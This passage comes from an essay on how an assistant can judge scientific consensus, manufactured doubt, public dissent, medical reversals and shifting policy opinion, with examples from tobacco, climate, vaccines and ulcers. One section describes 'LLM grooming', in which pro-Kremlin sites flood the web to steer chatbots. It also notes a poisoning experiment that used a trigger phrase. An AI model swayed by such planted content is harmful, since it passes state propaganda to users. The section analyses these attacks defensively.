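The first message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. It raised participants' own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile at most, and did not directly increase their support for public action. Adding that scientists see climate change as a crisis made no further difference.

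Both messages worked better on people who started with lower estimates of the consensus, including those on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. This is evidence against a strong version of Kahan's theory, which predicts that such people would resist the messages. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccines. They also found that such messages had a sizable effect on what people thought scientists believed and a small effect on people's own beliefs.

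A small effect can be worth having when the message is one sentence long and reaches millions of people. But the experiments measured opinion soon after a single reading, so they don't show how long the change lasts or what happens when someone contradicts the message. A federal agency, the CDC, now contradicts it on vaccines. In late 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whom they would follow if the American Medical Association (AMA) and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine's safety. In *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, 35 percent chose the AMA and 16 percent the CDC. CIDRAP's *Poll shows Americans trust AMA over CDC when it comes to vaccines* reports that 32 percent of Republicans would follow neither. "The experts agree" is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects both sets of experts, and an assistant would do better to explain how researchers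 compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones.

### When is public dissent evidence?

The public sometimes knows something that experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British government restricted the sale of sheep from the hills of Cumbria and expected the problem to pass within weeks. Its scientists had relied on how radioactive cesium behaves in clay soils, but plants in the peaty soil of the hills kept taking it up. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that they had correctly predicted the failure of an official trial that kept sheep in pens, because hill sheep do badly when fenced in. The last restrictions ended in 2012. The farmers' objections deserved weight because they came from long experience with hill sheep. A parent's report that her child reacted badly to a vaccine is also an observation that doctors should record, but it covers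 only one child.

When experts' recommendation depends on a value judgment, public dissent is also good evidence that the question is open. People who oppose a reactor near their homes may be unwilling to bear a small risk for the benefit of people elsewhere. Most of them aren't making a claim about physics that a nuclear engineer could refute, and her training gives her no special authority over whether they should accept the risk. The same goes for Republicans who accept the MMR vaccine but oppose requiring it for school.

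Dissent on a factual question is much weaker evidence when it follows party lines and has changed without new findings. If ten million people adopt a belief because the same few politicians and broadcasters stated it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what those few provide. The same applies to Democrats who accept vaccines out of party loyalty. Their belief is true, but the number of them who hold it adds little evidence for it.

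Scientists have political views too, and these could bias their judgments. In a 2009 Pew survey, only 6 percent of AAAS members called themselves Republicans. But if scientists just believed what their political allies believe, it would be odd for 88 percent of them to call GM food safe, or for 65 percent to want more nuclear plants, when environmental groups have campaigned against both. Evidence that doesn't depend on American politics, such as the Danish vaccine studies, is a better safeguard against this bias.

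An assistant can therefore treat the safety of approved GM foods, human evolution and the supposed link between vaccines and autism as settled, regardless of public opinion, and treat nuclear expansion and school vaccine requirements as contested. Public doubt about the settled questions is still a reason to explain the evidence instead of just stating the answer. When KFF asked about four false vaccine claims in 2026, only 1 percent of adults firmly believed them all, while 31 percent gave a mixture of mostly uncertain answers. Among people who used AI tools for health advice every week, 35 percent believed that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20 percent of those who never used them for this. The poll can't show whether the chatbots contributed to the belief or whether people with doubts were more inclined to consult them. Either way, many people who ask an assistant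 whether vaccines cause autism have not yet made up their minds.

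## How can manufactured doubt be told from genuine dissent?

*Manufactured doubt* is the appearance of scientific dispute, produced deliberately by a party that gains from it. Some of the doubt that pollsters measure began as the work of people paid to create it. An assistant that mistakes manufactured doubt for real disagreement among researchers will give false balance, but if it dismisses every critic who has a sponsor or a grudge, it risks treating an open question as settled.

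### The tobacco industry's campaign

In December 1952, Reader's Digest, which then had the largest circulation in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". In 1953, doctors at a New York cancer hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumors. Cigarette makers already had reason to believe such findings. Early in 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

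*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the tobacco industry's strategy, drawing on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed on a strategy in December 1953. John Hill, the firm's head, persuaded them to sponsor science instead of shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In January 1954 they announced a research committee in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, and they soon hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. That year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy", which emphasized studies favorable to the industry and questioned the others.

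The committee could help the tobacco companies without proving that cigarettes were safe. It supported research on other causes of lung cancer, including sound work by Wilhelm Hueper on asbestos, which gave the companies something else to blame. *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* recounts that by the 1970s the companies were also secretly paying social scientists to start controversies about the benefits of smoking. From 1949 to 1987 a federal rule required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, and the industry used it to insist on airtime for its side. A Brown & Williamson executive explained the aim in a 1969 memo, writing that "Doubt is our product".

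The public can read such memos because of whistleblowers and lawsuits. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies and that a 2006 court ruling barred American companies from re-creating them. The method may be older than the campaign. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that the sugar industry had set up in 1943 to fund favorable research.

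The campaign's effect is harder to judge. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money, so regulation might have come slowly anyway.

### From cigarettes to climate change

Oreskes and Conway traced manufactured doubt from tobacco to climate change partly through the people involved. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a research program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds from 1979. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later disputed the evidence on global warming.

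In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz told Republicans in a memo that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe that the science was settled. He recommended making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". The same memo warned that the scientific debate was closing against his side, so Luntz did not think the evidence was evenly balanced. In 2019 he told senators that he had been wrong.

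Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting warming for decades. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared all the available projections in company records from 1977 to 2003 with what happened afterwards. Between 63 and 83 percent were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, close to what academic and government scientists expected. Meanwhile the company told the public something else, including in a 2000 newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

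An accurate projection does not prove that executives believed it, because nobody in 1982 could check it against the next 40 years. Company scientists also published some of their work openly. The stronger evidence of bad faith is that Exxon's scientists had rejected the idea of a coming ice age, but according to Supran in PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, the company's public statements exaggerated uncertainties and promoted a myth about global cooling.

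### How honest studies can mislead

A campaign to manufacture doubt can succeed without any false studies. In Weatherall and colleagues' computer model, scientists compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They don't know whether the new one is better or worse, so they test it and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who start out skeptical of the new treatment, run no tests and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

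One round of the model is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time, and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients. A typical set of results would be:

| Patients helped, out of 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The treatment helped 110 of the 200 patients. The propagandist shares only the five studies in which it helped fewer than half of the patients, 18 of 50 in total.

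A policymaker thinks the true success rate is either 55 or 45 percent, and gives the higher rate a probability of 25 percent, which is odds of 1 to 3. Each success multiplies those odds by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by 11/9. If she reads all 20 studies, her odds become 1/3 × (11/9)¹¹⁰⁻⁹⁰, or about 18 to 1, so she is 95 percent confident that the treatment is better. If she reads only the propagandist's five, her odds become 1/3 × (11/9)¹⁸⁻³², or about 1 to 50, and her confidence falls to 2 percent.

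She might also consult some scientists directly. If they report average results, her confidence in the truth after one round is:

| Scientists she consults | Without a propagandist | With a propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 71% | 13% |
| 20 | 95% | 53% |

Even when a policymaker consults every scientist, the propagandist distorts her view by making her count the five misleading studies twice. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this double counting in their model because repetition influences real people too. Without it, the propagandist had less influence, but the results were otherwise similar. Over many rounds, and under many of the model's settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

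Large studies are the best protection against a propagandist who shares only misleading results. If each scientist tested 1,000 patients instead of ten, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. Adding scientists can make things worse if policymakers consult no more of them than before, because the propagandist then has more misleading studies to share. A propagandist who pays for research does best by running many tiny studies and publishing only those with favorable results.

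Weatherall and colleagues also modeled false balance by someone with no wish to deceive. They replaced the propagandist with a journalist who shared one result from each side in every round. Policymakers still moved toward the truth, but they never did better, and often did much worse, than when the journalist chose two results at random.

Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot prove that selective sharing delayed action on smoking. Their policymakers are also rather naive, since they never consider how the propagandist chose the studies. Suppose the policymaker in the example knew that 20 studies existed and that the propagandist had held back only those in which at least half the patients improved. The same five studies would then raise her confidence in the treatment to 89 percent, because a worse treatment would have produced about ten studies in which fewer than half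 improved. An assistant given a list of contrary studies should therefore find out the total number of studies, which is usually in a good systematic review.

### Signs of bad faith

Checking for fraud would not catch this propagandist, so people have looked for other signs that a dissenter is not arguing in good faith. Four come up often:

- *Funding*: someone who gains from doubt is paying the dissenter, especially in secret.
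- *Refusal to engage*: the dissenter addresses the public or legislators and does not answer specialists' replies.
- *Claims kept after refutation*: in 1994 seven tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, 31 years after a lawyer for one of their companies had called it addictive in an internal memo.
- *Shifting standards of proof*: the tobacco industry dismissed animal experiments because mice are not people, and then dismissed studies of people as mere statistics. The CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism is another example.

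Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, ask when dissent impedes scientific progress, which does not depend on the dissenter's motives. They think it does so when four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
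3. The research avoids risks to producers, such as needless regulation, at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall mainly on different people.

The last two conditions are an application of inductive risk. Dissent of this kind harms science because answering it takes researchers' time away from new work, and some avoid the subject or soften their conclusions for fear of attack. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* argues that such dissent can also encourage intellectual vices in people working under these pressures.

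*On epistemically detrimental dissent* replies that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for this harm, and that the essential ingredients are skewed research and effective publicity. Publicity does seem essential, but in the model of selective sharing the research itself is not skewed. The propagandist only has to skew the sample of it that people see.

### Would these tests spare a dissenter who was right?

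Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no test reliably separates harmful dissent from legitimate dissent. Motives are hard to discover and prove little, since a critic paid by a company can still find a real error. Industry also pays for much good research. Dissenters often challenge the accepted standards themselves, so faulting them for violating those standards assumes the standards are right. The two sides will rarely agree on whether a reply has met an objection, or on which risks it is fair to impose on whom. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that attempts to discredit dissenters will frighten off useful critics, and that many disputes blamed on doubt are really about values or distrust of scientists.

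The geochemist Clair Patterson is a good test case. In 1965 he argued, correctly, that industry, including the makers of leaded gasoline, had contaminated Americans with far more lead than was natural. The funding test would have counted against him at first, because the American Petroleum Institute had paid for some of his earlier research. He also had no training in toxicology, and he kept making his claim after leading toxicologists thought they had refuted it. But he published measurements that anyone with a clean enough laboratory could check, and he did not keep changing what he would accept as proof.

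Robert Kehoe, the best-known defender of the accepted view, ran a laboratory financed by companies that made or sold lead additives. Someone who applied the four signs only to dissenters could easily have dismissed Patterson, but anyone who applied them to both sides would have become suspicious of the consensus.

He is easily cleared under Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, because he was worried about the public and not about producers. A dissenter who correctly says that an alarming claim is exaggerated is harder to clear. If the claimed danger is severe, she will usually meet the first, third and fourth conditions just by disputing it, so whether she is cleared depends on whether her research violates established standards.

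Judging a view by its funding can also mislead when most experts accept that view. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* alleges that the sugar industry promoted fluoridation, which offered a way to reduce tooth decay without people eating less sugar. Even if this is true, the industry's support does not make fluoridated water any less effective at protecting teeth. The quality of the evidence from the studies that Cochrane pooled depends on how researchers carried them out.

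De Melo-Martín and Intemann are therefore right that these signs cannot show that a dissenter is mistaken, but the signs can show whether the *existence* of dissent is evidence that a question is open. If a few companies pay most of the scientists who doubt that smoking causes cancer, an outsider learns little by counting those scientists. Their arguments still deserve an answer, but specialists need not answer again each time someone pays to have an old argument repeated. Telling the public who paid also endangers honest critics much less than preventing anyone from speaking.

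### Flooding the web to influence AI

A campaign aimed at AI assistants doesn't need scientists. Assistants learn from web text, and many also search the web before answering, so anyone who publishes a claim often enough might get them to repeat it. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, after the large language models inside the assistants. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French agency Viginum exposed in February 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia and in chatbots' answers.

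NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, raised the alarm in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). A month later, academic researchers tested the claim and reached a much less alarming conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* The audits of 2026 also differ. They include NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, and *LLM grooming, measured*, a study by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies for a NATO research center in Riga.

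| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda claims, both well known and obscure | 5% supported the claim and 8% cited Pravda sites |
| NPR, August 2026 | False stories spread by China, Iran and Russia | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters |
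| GDI, October 2026 | Kremlin-aligned claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states |

Most of these rates measure different things. GDI's 70 percent includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. The two models it tested, Claude and Mistral, presented the claim as true in 28 and 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers. The Latvian study counted citations and found the answers generally factual.

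The first two audits are more alike, and they differ partly because of the questions they used. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards and for not publishing all of them. It also accuses NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with debunked ones, although The Decoder gives a breakdown that lists debunking separately, at 48.2 percent of answers.

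The same paper offers another explanation for the false answers. Of its 416 answers, 34 cited Pravda sites, and almost all of these were replies to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. A *data void* is a topic on which good sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever bad sources have written. The researchers concluded that assistants cite Pravda because they lack better sources, not because Russia has successfully groomed them. They asked only 13 questions, all in English and on one day, but their explanation fits GDI's high rate, since GDI deliberately chose topics with data voids.

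Lawfare points out, however, that a data void and a deliberate campaign can work together. Inventing an event creates a data void, because no reliable outlet reports things that did not happen. GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's answers varied over eight attempts, and some stated the capture as fact. Claude replied that Russia's defense ministry claimed the capture, that every report it could find came from Russian state media, and that it had found no independent confirmation.

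In the Latvian results, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids do not explain the citations. The Pravda network does not explain them either, since it supplied only 44 of the 4,531, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. Assistants mostly cited open sources such as the Russian foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. When the researchers asked in Russian about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, 80 percent of answers cited at least one hostile-state source, compared with 56.7 percent when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights.

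bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026) reports that two months before the study was published, the center's director said deliberate poisoning was the most likely cause, partly because a test in another country had found nothing similar. But the study found that 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers about the Swedish election cited such sources, and that exposure in Latvia did not rise before the vote. It attributes such citations mainly to how assistants choose sources in Russian.

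There is even less evidence that anyone has corrupted the models' training. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites research by Anthropic and two British institutes as showing that 250 documents are enough to plant information in a model. That experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing what they say about a subject covered by millions of other documents.

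Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites almost vanished from its search results, but about as many of its answers agreed with the false claims as before. The test covered only 34 pairs of answers, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

A campaign can also make a question look open without getting an assistant to state anything false. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 30 answers cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim, and a third of those presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". An assistant can avoid this by tracing each report to its origin, as Claude did for Volnoye, and telling the user when all the reports come from one interested party.

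## How often do settled questions reopen and open ones close?

Clair Patterson was right about lead, and other dissenters have been right about questions that most experts considered closed. These stories don't show how often this happens, because people remember the dissenters who won. An assistant needs some idea of the rate, and of which settled questions are most likely to reopen.

### Drifting continents and infected stomachs

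In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together and to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists in Europe and North America believed that continents stay where they are. They explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, and they objected that no known force could push a continent through the ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak. But the land bridge explanation also had a serious problem, because continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath the oceans and should not sink into it.

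The evidence that changed most geologists' minds came from the seafloor. Molten rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new seafloor forms at a ridge and spreads outward, the two sides of the ridge should have mirror-image magnetic stripes. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic measurements from a South Pacific ridge that were almost perfectly symmetrical. Within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

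Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, and a 1954 study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients had found no bacteria in the stomach. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. In Perth, Australia, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in nearly all of their ulcer patients. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. His experiment made the theory famous but did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers.

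Clinical trials provided much better evidence. In a 1993 trial by Enno Hentschel and colleagues, every patient took an acid-reducing drug, and half also took antibiotics while the other half took a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 8 percent of the antibiotic group and 86 percent of the placebo group.

In both cases the majority had good evidence for a narrow claim and drew a broader conclusion from it. Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener proposed could not move continents, but he did not rule out other forces. Acid-reducing drugs showed that less acid helps ulcers heal, but not why people get ulcers.

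### Reversal rates in medicine

Medicine has something closer to a rate. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Only 363 tested a practice doctors already used. Of those, 146 (40 percent) found the practice no better than a lesser or older treatment, 138 (38 percent) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

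The figure of about 40 percent is a share of the practices that researchers chose to test, though Advisory Board (2013) reported it as the share of current medical practices that may be ineffective. Researchers don't run trials on practices nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg, so the practices in trials are more doubtful than average. Journals may also prefer surprising results.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter method, counting only randomized trials and excluding 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews had refuted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* used a similar method for cancer journals.

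| Articles reviewed | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Trials in three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Trials in cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Some of the reversals are doubtful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list among them a British trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, in which the screened group had 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer. The margin of error ran from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more, so the trial had not shown that screening was useless. In 2020, after a longer follow-up, the trial's researchers reported a clear reduction in deaths during the first ten years. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended screening every two years from age 40.

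Thierry Poynard and colleagues avoided the bias toward doubtful practices by starting with published conclusions. In 2002 they reported on 474 conclusions about the liver diseases cirrhosis and hepatitis, from articles published between 1945 and 1999. Experts judged 60 percent still true, 19 percent obsolete and 21 percent false. The sample covers one specialty, and many of the conclusions came from single studies, which an assistant should not treat as settling a question.

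### Widely held or strongly supported?

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to infants at high risk of allergies until they turned three. The advice relied mainly on expert opinion and on the theory that early exposure causes allergy. In 2008 the academy withdrew it for lack of evidence. That year, Gideon Lack's research group reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as in Israel, where infants often eat peanut snacks.

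Lack's group then ran a trial called Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP). They randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanuts regularly or avoid them until age five. At five, 17 percent of those told to avoid peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 3 percent of those told to eat them. Since 2017, American guidelines have recommended giving infants at the highest risk peanut-containing food as early as four to six months, usually after an allergy test.

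Pediatricians had widely given the old advice, but the evidence for it was never strong. Several of Herrera-Perez and colleagues' reversals are similar. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although few trials had tested them in stroke patients. In a later trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those with thigh-length stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those without. The stockings also caused more blisters and other skin problems. One international group supported vitamin A supplements for young infants when the WHO considered the evidence insufficient.

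Hormone therapy for women after menopause had better support. Many observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took it, and by the 1990s it was one of the most commonly prescribed treatments in the United States. But a large randomized trial found no such protection. Women who took hormones also tended to be healthier and richer than those who didn't. Because the earlier studies shared this weakness, their number was less reassuring than it seemed.

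Reversals like these are a good reason to doubt medical advice based on a plausible mechanism, custom or only one kind of study, but much less reason to doubt a claim that several kinds of evidence support. An assistant should therefore check what a guideline is based on before calling the question settled. Many guidelines include ratings of their evidence.

### The pessimistic induction

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that scientific success is a poor guide to truth. He listed theories that worked well in their day but centered on things scientists now think do not exist, such as caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat, and the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. Philosophers call the argument that developed from this list the *pessimistic induction*: most successful past theories turned out to be false, so most successful current theories are probably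 false too.

One reply is that much of a theory can remain useful after the theory is rejected. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel used a theory of the ether to derive equations for how much light a surface reflects, and physicists still use the equations. Another reply is that the list includes weak theories. The theory that disease comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids lasted for centuries but predicted very little.

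Vickers's 95 percent test is a more useful reply, for sorting questions, to Laudan's induction, which covers every successful theory. Vickers says only that no claim passing his test has ever been overturned.

The ether is a difficult case for Vickers's rule. In the 1870s James Clerk Maxwell wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that there could be "no doubt" that a material substance fills the space between the planets, and most physicists then would have agreed. Vickers could answer that those physicists were a small and mostly European group, and that nobody had detected the ether directly. That is fair, but then few claims from before 1900 can test his rule, and newer claims have had less time to be overturned.

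Suppose historians checked 100 unrelated claims that met Vickers's conditions and found that all of them had survived. If each claim had a 3 percent chance of failing, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The result would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, but not that it is zero. A rate that low would still be far lower than the rates for medical practices, and low enough to justify stating such claims as the answer.

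### Disputes that closed

Smoking and lung cancer went from disputed to settled in about 15 years. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 other male patients. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the others. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, objected that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The first studies could not rule this out.

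In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, and a gene explains the whole difference, as Fisher proposed, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody had found such a gene. Other studies had followed healthy people for years and found more lung cancer among heavier smokers and less among those who had quit. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

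The existence of atoms also became settled when independent evidence agreed. Some leading chemists still doubted that atoms existed in 1900. Around 1908, Jean Perrin estimated the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance by several unrelated methods and got similar answers. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the most prominent doubters, soon accepted that atoms existed.

### Joseph Overton's window

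Policy questions can open and close without new evidence. In the mid-1990s Joseph Overton, a vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, proposed a way to describe this. According to Lehman (2009), who worked with him, Overton arranged policies on a scale from less free to more free, which he made vertical to avoid comparison with left and right. At any time, a range of neighboring policies on the scale, now called the *Overton window*, is politically acceptable, and politicians who support anything outside it risk losing votes.

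Lehman says politicians rarely move the Overton window by proposing something extreme, though commentators often suggest that a bold one can. In his account, social change comes first, then political change, then new policy. A policy can leave the window when the social movement behind it weakens. Alcohol was illegal throughout the United States in the 1920s, for example, but almost no politician proposes banning it now. The Mackinac Center adds that falsehoods and mistakes can also move the window, citing the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Being inside the window therefore does not show that the case for a policy is reasonable.

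The window is hard to measure. Overton's scale suits some policies better than others. Legal same-sex marriage, for example, gives couples more freedom but also extends a government institution. A politician may ignore a policy because it would lose her votes or because nobody cares about it, and her silence doesn't show which. If researchers identify the window by what politicians propose, they can't use it to explain those proposals.

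Researchers sometimes simply assume a window of acceptable attitudes. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) describes a computer simulation that penalizes people for expressing attitudes outside a "hard" window of fixed width. It also penalizes them for going beyond a "soft" window, the range of attitudes they remember others expressing. *POW* (2025), a study of the political positions that language models will express, treats its result as a snapshot and suggests that researchers develop standard measures.

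### Marriage in the polls

Opinion polls measure support, which is easier to define than acceptability. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people in 1958. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, but a year later only 20 percent approved. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997. Even these numbers depend on the question, as Gallup points out about its 1960s polls, because asking whether interracial marriage should be a crime is different from asking whether people approve of it.

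Support for legal same-sex marriage rose faster, from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. It has since fallen, mostly among Republicans. The figures below come from Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

| Support for legal same-sex marriage | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
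| All adults | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| Democrats | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Independents | 73% | 76% | 67% |
| Republicans | 55% | 41% | 37% |

The 2026 poll surveyed 1,001 adults and had a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the overall decline since 2022 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. The 18-point fall among Republicans is much too large to be chance. The gap between the parties was a record 47 points in 2025 and is now 50.

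*Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that legislators in at least 11 states recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Most stalled, but Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the Supreme Court to undo its 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide. The Court had turned away an appeal asking for the same thing.

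These bills make the question a political issue again, but under the epistemic criterion it reopens only if their supporters have found a better argument. Natural-law philosophers made their case against same-sex marriage long before 2022, so that case cannot explain why Republican support for same-sex marriage peaked that year and then fell.

### Questions that tip

Diana Hess calls a question's movement from open to settled, or from settled to open, *tipping*. Her 2009 book has a chapter about it, "Teaching in the Tip". In *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education*, her example of a question that closed is women's right to vote in the United States, which was once fiercely disputed in politics and now has almost no opponents.

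While a question is tipping, people disagree about whether it is still open as well as about the answer. Hess found that teachers responded in four ways. Some denied that the question was controversial and taught the answer they believed in. Others accepted that it was controversial and either favored one side anyway, avoided the subject, or tried to give each side a fair hearing. One teacher who opposed the death penalty taught it as a question with a clear right answer, although most Americans supported the death penalty at the time. A balanced lesson does not avoid the problem, because a parent who considers the question closed will see the lesson as propaganda.

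In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess defined a settled issue as one with broad agreement that a particular decision is well warranted. This definition combines agreement and justification, which can change separately. Agreement can grow or collapse while the arguments stay the same. An assistant that waits for broad agreement will therefore be late to recognize some well-justified answers, and it may abandon others because they have become unpopular.

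The end of a controversy may also be a step backward. Hartsell and Harden (2016), in *Controversy's Graveyard*, object to the assumption that disputes fade because society has found a better answer. Their main example is *ability grouping*, which means teaching pupils of different measured ability separately. In 1893 the National Education Association, an American teachers' organization, said that schools should teach every subject to all pupils in similar ways. By 1918 it was suggesting separate academic tracks. Schools were growing rapidly with immigration, and new intelligence tests seemed to offer a fair way to sort pupils. Few people challenged the practice for about four decades, and those who did mostly asked whether it helped pupils learn. Hartsell and Harden say that colleges of education now treat the question as closed again, partly because courses on teaching technique have displaced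 courses on the purposes of education.

Hartsell and Harden show that silence about ability grouping is not evidence in its favor, though showing that the practice is unjust would take further arguments. Black men's right to vote in the American South is a clearer case. By the early 1900s, national politicians had largely stopped arguing about it because Southern states had taken the right away from most Black men and Congress had stopped trying to restore it. The people with the strongest objections no longer had representatives to voice them.

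Petrovic warns that standards of reason may also change over time. If so, the epistemic criterion would not fully protect an assistant from the prejudices of its period. But people can still criticize those standards, as opponents of slavery did when almost everyone in power accepted it.

### Models trained up to a fixed date

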